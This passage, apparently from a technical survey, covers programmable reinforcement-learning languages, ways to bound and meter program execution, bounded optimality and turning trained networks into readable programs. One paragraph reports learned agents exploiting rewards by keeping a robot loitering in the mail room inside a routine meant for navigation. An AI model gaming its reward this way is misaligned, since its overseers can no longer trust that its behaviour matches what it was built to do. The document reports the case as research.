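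In the maze, a standard planning algorithm solved the original problem in 4,544 seconds and the reduced one in 185. Constructing the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, so the total was a little under a quarter of the original time. The gap was larger in the learning experiment, which was averaged over ten runs. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state, needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000. Even after 20,000,000, it had not done as well as HAMQ-learning. Parr and Russell point out that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the machines. The figures also exclude the time spent writing those machines and come from a single maze.

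### Interrupts, parameters and the stack

HAMs are awkward to write. If a robot must clean its camera lens whenever it gets dirty, the programmer has to insert a test for dirt after every state of every machine. A routine for crossing a room needs a separate copy for each direction. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) added features that most programming languages have. With parameters, one routine can serve every direction and speed. An interrupt suspends a routine to clean the lens, then resumes it where it left off. An abort abandons the routine, for instance when the battery is low. Memory variables store values from a finite range.

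In the test problem, which had 38,400 states, a robot delivers mail and patrols a building of similar rooms while keeping its battery charged and its lens clean. The extended language needed 9 machines for this, and plain HAMs needed 63. The program left 7,816 choice points and 15,800 values to learn, compared with 307,200 values for ordinary Q-learning. Equivalent programs in the two languages give identical reductions and speedups, so the advantage of the new features is that they make the program easier to write, reuse and, presumably, read.

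The name of a routine in such a program can mislead readers about what the agent has learned to do. Andre and Russell had assumed that the robot would patrol four locations when there was no mail. They wrote a routine called Nav for travelling to a given destination and left the route to be learned. The rewards favoured waiting in the mail room, so the agents learned to make choices inside Nav that kept the robot there. A trace would have shown a call to Nav with a patrol location as its destination while the robot stayed in the mail room, because nothing in the program enforced the routine's intended meaning. When they added a constraint against loitering, Nav worked as intended, but the robot learned a less rewarding policy. They suggest this as a normal way of working, in which the designer examines the learned behaviour and adjusts the program.

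Andre and Russell went on to build the language into Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, which added recursion and complex data structures. In the resulting language, ALisp, a partial policy is ordinary code with a few special commands. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (2017) gives an example in this style, which amounts to:

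```
Navigate:       speed := choose(Slow, Fast)
                Move(speed)

Move(speed):    while not at the destination:
                    direction := choose(West, South, North, East)
                    go one step in that direction at that speed
```

Running it requires a stack, which records the position, parameters and local variables of every active routine. The stack corresponds to the remaining program and the memory in the cart's configuration. A choice point is an environment state together with a stack that has a choice on top. The same grid square therefore has separate learned values under Move(Slow) and Move(Fast).

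Some choice points don't need their own learned values. When Navigate chooses Fast, Move chooses a direction next, before the robot moves. The choice of Fast yields no reward and its outcome is certain, so its value equals that of the best direction under Move(Fast). The 2017 algorithm detects these internal transitions during training and computes the value of the earlier choice from the values of later ones. It clearly outperformed earlier algorithms on a standard taxi problem and a much more complex robot-soccer task.

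### Golog and the best completion of a program

Golog, a language for programming robots and other agents, builds the history of a run into the configuration. It rests on the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. With S₀ for the empty sequence, a cart that has gone FAST, FAST and SLOW is in this situation:

do(SLOW, do(FAST, do(FAST, S₀)))

An axiom uses the history of actions to define the distance, which is not stored anywhere. Each FAST reduces the distance by two, and each SLOW reduces it by one. If the cart started at six, its distance in this situation is one. Further axioms define when each action is possible. A configuration here pairs the program still to run with the actions already performed.

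Golog has the usual sequences, tests, conditionals, loops and recursive procedures. It also has two constructs that leave a choice open, one between two actions and one over the value of an argument. The relation Do(δ, s, s′) holds when running program δ from situation s can end in situation s′. This is a big-step description, but s′ is itself a list of actions, so the result includes a record of what was done. An interpreter runs a program by proving that some s′ satisfies the relation, and the proof yields the actions to perform.

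Plain Golog accepts any choices that let the program finish. *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) added probabilities and rewards to the language to create DTGolog. DTGolog represents an uncertain action by a list of possible outcomes. For example, a robot that sets off for a room arrives with probability 0.9 and ends up in the hall with probability 0.1. The programmer must also supply a condition that the robot can check to find out which outcome occurred. The interpreter then looks for the completion of the program with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of stages, called the horizon. To calculate the expected reward, it averages over the outcomes at an uncertain action and takes the value of the better option at an open choice.

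The programmer decides how much to leave open, from every action, which requires the interpreter to solve the full decision problem, to none, which leaves it nothing to calculate. Boutilier and colleagues argue that the most useful programs are often in between, and they built a prototype office robot that delivers mail using this approach.

DTGolog plans rather than learns. Unlike HAMQ-learning, it needs the probabilities in advance, but the robot never has to try a bad option to find out that it is bad.

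### Choice as a maximum

HAMs and DTGolog were made for controlling agents. Abadi and Plotkin (2020), in *Smart Choices and the Selection Monad*, asked what an open choice means in a mostly ordinary programming language. One of their inspirations was SmartChoices, an approach that lets a programmer write a binary search without saying where to split the array. The program reports a cost for each further split, and the implementation uses machine learning or some other method to find good places to split.

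Their first language has two special constructs. "M or N" offers a choice between two programs, and "r · M" adds the reward r to whatever M earns. For example, this program returns false with a reward of 6:

(5 · true) or (6 · false)

Small-step rules run the ordinary parts of a program. Each "or" has one transition per branch, labeled with the branch taken. Following every branch gives a finite tree with rewards along its paths and final values at its leaves. Abadi and Plotkin treat this tree as a one-player game. A strategy fixes which branch to take at each "or", and the program's result is the outcome of the strategy with the highest total reward. If several strategies tie, the rules select the one that goes left first.

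Nobody has to list all the strategies. Abadi and Plotkin prove that three local rules give the same answer. In these rules, Op gives a reward and a final value, V is a finished value, and E and F are trees:

```
Op(V)       =  reward 0, value V
Op(r · E)   =  Op(E) with r added to its reward
Op(E or F)  =  Op(E) if its reward is at least that of Op(F), otherwise Op(F)
```

The cart's choice at a distance of four becomes:

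(−3 · −2 · stopped) or (−2 · −2 · −2 · stopped)

The left side earns −5 and the right side −6, so the result is FAST. At five, both options earn −7, and the rules select FAST because the programmer wrote it first.

Abadi and Plotkin also give a denotational semantics. Choices make it hard to define each part of a program separately, because the right option depends on what the rest of the program will earn. The selection monad deals with the problem by treating the rest of the program as an input. With X for the set of options and R for the set of rewards, it is:

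S(X) = (X → R) → X

An element of S(X) takes a function that scores each option, and it returns one of the options. An option's score is the reward that the rest of the program would earn after that option. For example, argmax is an element that returns an option with the highest score. The full version returns a reward along with the option.

A monad is a standard way of chaining computations. To chain two choices here, we first work out, for each option in the earlier choice, which later option would be selected and what reward would result. Those rewards become the scores for the earlier choice. For the cart at six, we find that the choice at four is worth −5 and the choice at five is worth −7 before comparing −8 with −9. The calculation works backwards, as in dynamic programming and the weakest-preexpectation method for proving facts about probabilistic programs.

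By the adequacy theorem, a program's denotational meaning, when nothing follows the program, agrees with the reward and final value of the best strategy in the operational account. The operational account compares whole strategies, while the denotational account makes each choice where it occurs, given the scores of what follows. People can therefore use the denotational account to reason about part of a program without examining every run that contains it. For example, r · (M or N) always means the same as (r · M) or (r · N), so a compiler can replace either with the other.

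### When nobody can compute the best option

Both accounts assume a way to find the best option, which Abadi and Plotkin acknowledge is often unrealistic. In the binary search, the optimal first split lands exactly on the item sought, and anything that could reliably choose that split would not need to search.

Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Ghyselen (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning, Effect Handlers, and the State Monad*, argue that the assumption rules out reinforcement learning altogether. Their example is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. To choose as the selection monad prescribes, the gambler would have to simulate playing every machine, know each machine's full distribution of winnings, and pick the machine with the highest average. The difficulty is that the gambler does not know these distributions. A cart on a real track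 likewise cannot go FAST, note the result, and return to where it was to try SLOW.

Dal Lago and colleagues propose effect handlers instead. In a language with handlers, a program can issue an operation such as "choice" without defining what it does. A separate piece of code, the handler, receives the operation and the rest of the program, computes an answer, and resumes the program with it. Their approach uses four main operations. "Choice" requests an action, "do" performs it, "observe" reads the result, and "reward" reports how good the result was. One handler represents the environment and deals with "do" and "observe". Another contains the learning algorithm and deals with "choice" and "reward".

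The learner's handler passes a memory from each operation to the next. In the bandit program, the memory holds each machine's average reward and play count, along with the last choice. For each "choice", the handler returns the machine with the best average 95% of the time and a random machine otherwise. For each "reward", it updates the average of the machine it last chose. The program plays one of six machines in each of 500 rounds and never computes what the other five would have paid. To try a different learning algorithm, a programmer loads a different handler and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

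The program has to perform its operations in the right order. If the cart's program reported the reward for one move only after requesting the next, the learner's handler would credit the wrong choice. Dal Lago and colleagues define a type system that tracks which operations still lack a handler, so that a program cannot unexpectedly get stuck on one, but it does not check their order. They outline a system that would require exactly one "do" and one "reward" after every "choice", but they leave the details of how it would work with handlers to future research.

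Plotkin and Xie (2025), in *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)*, answer the objection differently. They keep the forecast of future rewards but let the programmer decide what to do with it. Their handlers receive two functions. The function k resumes the program with a given answer, and l returns the loss (a reward with its sign reversed) that would follow from that answer. In their worked example, a program requests true or false. After true it incurs a loss of 2 and returns the letter a, and after false it incurs a loss of 4 and returns b. The handler is:

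```
y := l(true);  z := l(false);
if y ≤ z then k(true) else k(false)
```

Here l(true) evaluates to 2 and l(false) to 4, so the handler resumes with true, and the program returns a. This handler reproduces the optimal choice of the earlier language, but others need not. One receives the current parameters of a prediction model, finds the slope of l with respect to each, subtracts 0.01 (the step size) times that slope from the parameter to reduce the loss, and resumes with the new values. This is gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, and it requires no knowledge of the best parameters. Another handler tries two step sizes and returns the one with the lower loss.

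This removes the need to find the best option but not the need to look ahead, because l obtains its answer by evaluating the rest of the program. That is possible when the rest of the program is a formula or a simulation, but not when it moves the cart on a real track. Plotkin and Xie accept that l isn't useful for basic reinforcement learning such as the bandit problem, since the losses arrive directly. They consider it useful for deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks approximate the policy and training requires gradients.

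### Comparing the languages

| Language | What a step is | What settles a choice | Does every run end? | What a trace shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMs | A move to the next machine state | Learned values at choice points | No | Machines called and options taken |
| ALisp | A step of ordinary code | Learned values at choice points | No | Routines, their parameters and options taken |
| DTGolog | An action added to the history | A planner that uses known probabilities | No | Actions performed |
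| Choices and rewards, with the selection monad | A simplification of the program, or a branch at "or" | The highest total reward | Yes | Branches and their rewards |
| Handlers with a learner's memory | A simplification of the program, or a handler's answer | A learning algorithm in a handler | Yes, for the core language | Operations and answers |
| Handlers with forecast losses | A simplification of the program, with the loss it incurs | Any handler the programmer writes | Yes, for a restricted subset | The forecast for each option tried |

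In a HAM, machines cannot call each other in a cycle, which limits stack depth but not run length. One of Parr and Russell's examples is a machine that repeatedly chooses right or down, with nothing in it to stop the repetition. ALisp and Golog allow loops and recursion. DTGolog's horizon limits the number of stages over which the interpreter sums rewards, but a loop that only tests a condition would use no stages.

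Abadi and Plotkin prove that every program in their language terminates, so the language cannot express policies that run forever, such as an endless patrol. They suggest adding a limited form of recursion, which would allow runs of any length fixed in advance. Dal Lago and colleagues only remark that standard methods would prove termination for their core language. Plotkin and Xie show how handlers can make a program run forever even without loops. In their example, an operation returns a function that issues the same operation again, so the program returns to its starting point each time the handler responds. Their termination theorem covers programs whose effects can be ordered so that each operation takes and returns only values involving earlier effects. All their examples satisfy this condition.

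None of these theorems supplies a number of steps, so a policy in any of these languages would still need a step budget.

The main gain for a reader is that a trace can include a comparison. The trace of the first cart's program could not show why it subtracted 2 rather than 3. At a choice point, a log can record that FAST scored −5, SLOW scored −6, and the program took FAST. This comes closer to explaining the action than "d > 3 is true" does. But the learned scores are estimates, and the log does not show how far off they might be.

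With forecast losses, the reader can check each score because the trace contains the evaluation behind it. In Plotkin and Xie's example, the steps that lead to a loss of 4 appear in full even though the program never took that branch. The rules treat this loss as a number that l returns and do not count it as a loss of the run. A reader has to make the same distinction, or the log will seem to show the program taking both branches. DTGolog's history, by contrast, lists every action but no tests or rejected options, so it doesn't show why the robot acted as it did.

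Large problems may have too many choice points to store their values in a table, so Parr and Russell suggest approximating the values. If a neural network does this, every choice becomes a call to an oracle, but the written part of the program still limits the effect of the oracle's answers. For example, the cart's program stops at a distance of one regardless of the network's output. Inside Nav, however, the program allowed any route, including one that went nowhere.

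## What does a bound on execution guarantee, and how is it enforced?

A bound guarantees only that one measured quantity stays within a limit. With a budget of three steps, the cart's program always finishes a decision within three steps, but nothing limits the number of decisions. If the wheels spin on ice at a distance of two, SLOW may not move the cart, and the program would then choose SLOW forever, taking three steps each time. Adding a limit of 20 decisions per episode would cap the episode at 60 steps. The step budget would still be needed, because without it a single decision could go on forever.

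Memory, time and money need their own limits, in addition to a limit on steps. A program that starts with 2 and squares the current value 40 times takes 40 steps, if each multiplication counts as one. The final number has about a trillion binary digits and would fill 137 gigabytes. Steps also differ in how long they take and what they cost. Providers of commercial language models usually charge by the amount of text, so two runs of a policy with ten calls each can have very different bills.

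An ordinary feed-forward network passes data once through a fixed series of layers, so the computation for each decision is already bounded. The network described earlier, for example, uses 4,864 multiplications per decision. Bounds matter more for policies that can repeat work, such as a program with loops, a recurrent network that updates its state until it settles, a search that looks ahead until it finds a good plan, or an agent that calls a language model repeatedly.

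No tool can compute a bound for every program. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm et al., 2008) points out that such a tool would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Suppose the tool returned a number N such that the program, if it halts at all, halts within N steps. We could run the program for N steps, and if it was still going, we would know that it never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Engineers therefore restrict the language, accept only programs that a checker can prove will end, or stop the run with a meter.

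### A language without endless loops

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), describe a language in which every program halts. Its programs work on registers, each of which holds a whole number from zero upwards. Three instructions change a register: X = Y copies a number, X = X + 1 adds one, and X = 0 resets. The other two, LOOP X and END, mark a block of instructions to repeat. This program doubles X:

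```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

The block runs as many times as the value X had when the loop began. If X starts at 3, the program adds one to X three times and leaves it at 6. If the loop checked X again after each round, it would never end, because X keeps growing. Since the count is fixed on entry, a loop must halt if its block halts, however deeply the loops are nested.

Meyer and Ritchie also show how to calculate a time limit from the program's text. Their Bounding Theorem uses a series of functions in which f₁ doubles a number, f₂(x) is 2 to the power x, f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, and so on. For a program of k instructions with loops nested n deep, applying fₙ k times to the largest starting number gives an upper bound on the running time. The doubling program has three instructions and one level of loops, so starting from 3, the bound is 3 doubled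 three times, or 24. The program takes 3 steps, since Meyer and Ritchie don't count LOOP and END as steps.

One more level of nesting makes a large difference:

```
LOOP Y
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

This program doubles X and repeats the doubling Y times. If X starts at 1 and Y at 30, it performs more than a billion additions. Meyer and Ritchie admit that a program whose best bound is f₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because for inputs above two its running time would exceed the lifetime of the Milky Way. They also prove that no procedure can always tell whether a program with three or more levels of loops runs faster than its nesting suggests, so we can't always find a tighter bound.

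A language in which every program halts also cannot express everything that a computer can compute. Wikipedia's *LOOP (programming language)* gives the fast-growing Ackermann function as an example of a function that no LOOP program can compute. We can prove that such functions exist by numbering all the LOOP programs that take one number and return one as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and defining D(n) as the result of running Pₙ on n, plus one. A computer can always work out D(n), because Pₙ always halts. But D differs from each Pₙ on input n, so no LOOP program computes D.

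Few policies would need a function like D, since LOOP programs can already add, multiply, raise to powers and find prime numbers. A more practical limitation is that a loop cannot stop early. If the cart searches 1,000 stored routes for the first clear one and finds it on the third try, the loop still runs 997 more times.

### Proving a limit before the run

A checker lets the programmer write ordinary loops but accepts only programs that it can prove will end. The usual method is to find a ranking function, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, define as a quantity that falls with every iteration and is never negative when an iteration starts. A whole number can't keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the loop must end. Take this loop:

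```
while d > 1:  go SLOW
```

On a dry track, d is a ranking function, and the loop runs five times when it starts from a distance of six. SLOW may leave d unchanged on ice, so d is not a ranking function there. A proof that a policy's loop ends may therefore depend on a model of the track as well as on the program.

Some loops end for less obvious reasons. Li and colleagues give this example:

```
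while x > 0:
    x := x − y
    y := y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, then x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. It rises at first because subtracting a negative y makes x larger. No function of the form ax + by + c works for every starting point. Its value falls by ay − b in each iteration, and this can't be positive for every y unless a is zero. If a is zero, the function depends only on y and eventually becomes negative, while a large enough x keeps the loop going. Two functions used in turn solve this problem. While y is zero or less, −y falls. Once y is positive, x falls until the loop ends.

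Li and colleagues have a language model propose the ranking function and a conventional verifier check it. The model fills in four gaps in a copy of the program. The verifier confirms that the model hasn't changed the original code and that the proposed function decreases. If the check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof. On 358 C programs known to terminate, this method proved termination for 333, or 346 when combined with an existing tool. Neither could prove termination for the remaining 12. The proofs assume that no number grows too large for the processor's format, which needs a separate check.

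The core of the Linux operating system, the kernel, uses a verifier to check small programs called eBPF programs. Users load these into the kernel to filter network traffic, for example, and an endless loop could hang the machine. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes how the verifier follows every path through a program while tracking the range of values each variable could have. If a variable lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier examines one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. Until Linux 5.3, it rejected every program that contained a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but each repetition counts towards its limit of one million inspected instructions. If a loop of 20 instructions with a few branches repeats 100 times, it uses several thousand of that million. An accepted program runs at full speed because it doesn't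 need time-consuming checks along the way.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to get safe programs accepted. In 27 of these, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. For similar reasons, the developers of one cache had to split their code into seven programs when two could have been enough. The verifier limits how much work it does to check a program, so it can reject one that has many branches even if each run is short.

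Other rejections happen because the verifier tracks each variable separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte area of memory. If the first piece takes u bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − u, so together they always fit. The verifier records only that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800, so it adds the two maximums, gets 1,600, and rejects the program. This check concerns memory, but a checker that tracks only ranges can fail to prove termination for the same reason.

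Such rejections can be hard to understand. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a correct program that adds one to a number and returns the last binary digit. The verifier rejects it for an "invalid mem access". The error message identifies the instruction that failed the check, but the program lost the necessary information at an earlier instruction, and the developer has to find that one by hand. Better checkers reject fewer safe programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects because of unsafe operations on branches that can never run. An improved version accepts all five.

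Another remedy is for the user to supply a proof, which the kernel only has to check. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps. The kernel's safety then depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Keel also has a time counter and a memory counter, which start at values proportional to the size of the input. The code lowers them before every loop whose length depends on the input and before every request for memory. Cai and colleagues use these counters to prove that Keel's time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input.

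### From steps to seconds

A moving cart needs an answer within a certain time, and a bound on the number of steps doesn't guarantee that. A task's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given machine. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the common method in most of industry is to run the task on many inputs and record the longest time. The result is usually too low, because the worst input may not be among those tested.

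A guarantee requires an analysis that covers every possible run. This analysis simplifies the program and the processor, and any error in its time bound has to be an overestimate. Like a cautious verifier, it can therefore rule out acceptable programs. If the cart's program never takes more than 8 milliseconds but the analysis can only prove a bound of 15, an engineer with a 10-millisecond deadline has to reject a program that would always have met it.

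Modern processors make the analysis difficult. They keep recently used data and instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache, and they guess which branch a program will take and start on it early. Wilhelm and colleagues report that the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. Adding up the slowest time for each instruction gives a very loose bound, and it isn't safe to assume that the slowest case for one instruction always leads to the slowest run. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole task slower. The processor used the saved time to load instructions for the wrong branch, and these pushed useful contents out of the cache.

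A neural network's decision time can therefore vary even though the number of multiplications doesn't. In *MultiVic*, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) note that graphics processors, the usual hardware for large networks, have unpredictable timing, partly because their units interfere with one another when they share memory. They built a processor in which each core has a private memory and a central core moves data between them on a schedule fixed in advance. They ran a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a network, 100 times on each version of the design. The times varied very little, and the remaining variation came from the external memory. The schedule can be fixed because data takes the same route through an ordinary network whatever the input. A network that skips some calculations for easy inputs would need additional assumptions.

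*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a trained feed-forward network into C code for use in aircraft. An analyser estimates the worst-case time for each layer, and the tool then assigns the layers to processor cores before the network runs. The paper adds a margin to each worst-case time to allow for interference in shared memory, but it doesn't study that interference in detail, so the guarantee holds only if the margin is large enough.

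### Stopping a run with a meter

A meter can stop a program even if nobody has proved anything about it. The cart's step budget is one example. Another is the gas limit on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger on which people can run programs. Each instruction uses some amount of gas, and the person who starts a program limits the total. If each round of an endless loop uses 10 units of gas and the limit is 100, the program stops after ten rounds.

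A meter also stops some useful runs before they finish, because it can't distinguish an endless loop from a program that needs one more step. A counter that acts only between steps can't interrupt a long step. If a step calls a language model that takes a minute to answer, the counter can't stop the run until the minute is over.

A timer can interrupt a program in the middle of a step, but stopping there is sometimes unsafe. Jia and colleagues built Rex, an alternative to eBPF without the verifier. Programmers write kernel extensions in a restricted form of the Rust language, and a hardware timer regularly checks how long each extension has been running. If an extension has exceeded its limit, Rex normally sends it straight to a clean-up routine. But if the extension is in the middle of a kernel function, Rex waits for that function to finish, because stopping it could leave the kernel's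 records half updated. The extension may therefore run past its nominal limit.

### What to do when the budget runs out

A designer has to choose what happens when a budget runs out, as with the cart's TIMEOUT rule. Ethereum undoes the program's changes to the ledger but keeps the fee. Rex releases any resources the extension was holding, returns a default error code, and removes the extension from the kernel, along with any others that share its data. A cart can't use Ethereum's rule because nothing can undo two cells of travel.

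Stopping can also be unsafe for systems other than aircraft in flight. Removing a kernel extension that filters hostile network traffic protects the kernel from a runaway program but leaves the traffic unfiltered. A robot arm that cuts its power may drop what it is holding. A cart that stops for an obstacle while on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

Whether the default is safe can also depend on when the budget runs out. Suppose the cart needs one cell to brake. If the budget runs out at a distance of two, STOP leaves the cart one cell from the obstacle, but at a distance of one, STOP comes too late to prevent a collision. The TIMEOUT rule doesn't rule out this second case, so the designer has to show that the cart is never moving at a distance of one when a timeout occurs.

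The default action also needs resources, so the limit has to leave some in reserve. Rex gives an extension eight 4-kilobyte pages of working memory, but checks whether the extension's own code has used more than four. The rest is for kernel functions and the clean-up. If the clean-up ran out of memory, it could crash the kernel it is supposed to protect.

### The best program for the machine

A program wastes less work when interrupted if it already has a usable answer. Russell and Subramanian turned this into a theory of how to design an agent for limited hardware. They begin with the perfectly rational agent, whose function earns the highest average score V over a set of environments E:

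f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

The definition ignores the machine, so the best function may be one that no program can compute in time. Their alternative is a bounded-optimal agent, whose program is the best of those that machine M can run:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

L_M is the set of programs that run on the machine M. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs. At least one of these must have the best average result in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

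Their worked example has three decision procedures. Each has a quality, which is the average reward for following its advice, and a running time:

| Procedure | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r₂ | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r₃ | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, with every moment equally likely. At the deadline, the agent follows the best procedure that has finished. If it runs all three in order, r₁ finishes after 2 seconds and r₂ after 7, while r₃ would need until 14. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3. The value of the program is:

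0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

r₃ gives the best advice, but running it alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 because it usually doesn't finish in time. Running only r₂ is worth 0.25, the same as the full sequence. On a machine twice as fast, r₃ finishes in 3.5 seconds. Running it alone is then worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, compared with 0.435 for the full sequence, so the best program changes even though the task and the procedures are the same.

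Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine has to read the postal code on each one before the next arrives. It can choose from 40 networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It also has a procedure that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin, so it always has an answer ready and the letters never jam. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and it also handled irregular arrivals better. These gains depend on the designer knowing how accurate and how fast each network is, and how often letters arrive.

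Bounded optimality doesn't make a policy easier to read. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". Under their definition, an unreadable program ranks above a readable one if its average score is even slightly higher. A designer who wants a policy to be both bounded optimal and readable has to make readability part of the score or restrict L_M to readable programs.

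### Stress tests of a training loop

Budgets are harder to enforce when a run lasts hours and may crash partway through. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) tested this with a simulated system that repeatedly trains a robot to fold shirts. In each round, the system selects tasks and data, trains the robot, evaluates it, decides whether to continue, and adjusts the training settings. An automated planner picks the adjustments from a fixed list, but it can't change the goal, the evaluation or the budget. A run succeeds if the robot folds correctly in at least 95% of 1,000 trials. The budget is measured in simulated GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour).

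Ma and Wu ran the system 50 times at each of four budgets:

| Budget (GPU-hours) | Average spent | Runs that reached the target | Average true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.4 | 0 of 50 | 62% |
| 40 | 39.6 | 0 of 50 | 71% |
| 80 | 80.0 | 0 of 50 | 92% |
| 160 | 103.0 | 50 of 50 | 96% |

The limit held in all 200 runs, apart from rounding errors of at most about a hundred-trillionth of a GPU-hour. The system checked the limit at every log entry, counting both completed and unfinished work, because a run could exceed the limit partway through and still end with a total within it. As the table shows, every run with an 80 GPU-hour budget stopped before reaching the target, which runs with the larger budget reached after an average of 103 GPU-hours.

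Restarting on different hardware changes the price of the remaining work. If B is the budget, H the amount already spent, e the cost of the final evaluation and r the price of one more training step, the number of further steps can be at most:

(B − H − e) / r, rounded down

Suppose the budget is 20 GPU-hours, the system has used 1, and the evaluation takes 0.2. If the system restarts on eight processors with half-hour steps, each step takes 4 GPU-hours, so it can run four more and still complete the evaluation. Ma and Wu tested 40 such restarts, with more or fewer processors than before, and all completed the evaluation within 20 GPU-hours.

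They also crashed the system at 24 different points in each of ten runs. All 240 restarts produced the same final result as an uninterrupted run, but only 210 had the same trace. In the other 30, the crash came after the planner had returned an answer but before the system had saved it, so the system queried the planner again. This was harmless because the planner was a fixed table of rules and returned the same answer both times, but a language model might have returned a different one.

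Repeating an action in the outside world can be worse. Suppose the cart's computer issues FAST and crashes before recording it. After the restart, its log looks the same whether or not the cart moved. If the computer sends FAST again, the cart may move four cells instead of two. If it doesn't, the cart may not move. Ma and Wu show that no recovery rule based only on the log can avoid both errors. The computer needs either information from outside, such as a measurement of the cart's position, or wheels that ignore a command if they have already received one with the same number.

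The accounting has the same weakness. The limit applies only to the simulated hours recorded in the log, and Ma and Wu did not measure electricity use or cloud bills. If power fails after a training step but before the log entry, the system may run the step twice but record it only once. The system detected all 70 altered or damaged files in the tests, but someone able to rewrite the whole log could also recalculate its checksums and avoid detection. Ma and Wu tested one kind of task in one simulator, which they had tuned so that the target was within reach. Their results show that the budget rule worked as specified in that system, but not how often it would fail with real hardware and a real planner.

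### Harm within the limit

The shortest program in the cart's grammar is the single word FAST. It always halts, uses one step per decision, and needs no loop, proof or meter. From a distance of six, it hits the obstacle after three steps, whereas the safe program stopped in front of it after ten.

For this reason, the eBPF verifier checks much more than termination. As eBPF Docs explain, a program must also not read arbitrary memory or keep a lock that other programs are waiting for. A program could do either within a few instructions.

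A limit on the number of actions restricts the total harm if the harm from each action is also limited. If a delivery robot can make at most 20 purchases of at most $50 each, it can't spend more than $1,000. Without the limit on each purchase, a single purchase could empty the account. For the cart, the corresponding rule would permit FAST only at distances of three or more, and someone would have to prove or enforce it separately from the step budget.

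## How can a trained network become a program with explicit rules?

Most policies trained today are neural networks, and a reader learns very little from an exact trace of a network. Researchers have four main ways to get something more readable. They can fit a program to the network's behaviour, train a program directly, convert a network with memory into a finite-state machine, or study the network's weights until they understand its algorithm.

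If the program replaces the network and drives the cart, its trace records what happened. If the network stays in use, the program only describes the network, and its trace might show SLOW when the network issued FAST. Someone then has to measure how closely the program matches the network, which is called its fidelity.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 88 works up to 2024 that produce readable policies. Of these, 54 learn the readable policy directly and 34 fit a readable substitute to an existing policy. Decision trees are the most common form.

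### Fitting a program to the network

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) sets up the problem in a way that many later papers follow. In its framework, PIRL, a person supplies a small policy language and a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs to consider. The task is to find the program within the sketch that earns the most reward. Verma and colleagues tested their search method, NDPS, mainly on a simulated car with 29 sensors in the racing game TORCS.

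Programs in their language read the recent history of each sensor. The sketch for the car allows if-else tests on the sensors, with a PID controller in each branch. A PID controller is a standard formula for keeping a reading near a target. It adds up the current error, the sum of recent errors and the rate of change, each multiplied by a constant. The sketch leaves open the tests, the constants and the number of branches. NDPS fills them in as follows:

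1. Train a network to drive, using ordinary deep reinforcement learning.
2. Drive a lap with the network and record the sensor readings and actions.
3. Generate programs that imitate these actions, try them on the track, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
4. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the network would have done at each point.
5. List programs with a similar structure, fit their constants, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
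6. Repeat the last two steps until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 is necessary because the program makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the program steers towards a wall, the network's laps contain no example of how to recover. Without this step, NDPS found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish a lap. It also failed without the sketch.

Here is one of the programs it found, for acceleration, in simpler notation:

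```
if −0.001 < track_position < 0.001 then target := 0.44 else target := 0.40
acceleration := 3.97 × (target − engine_speed)
              + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − engine_speed)
              + 48.79 × (previous engine_speed − engine_speed)
```

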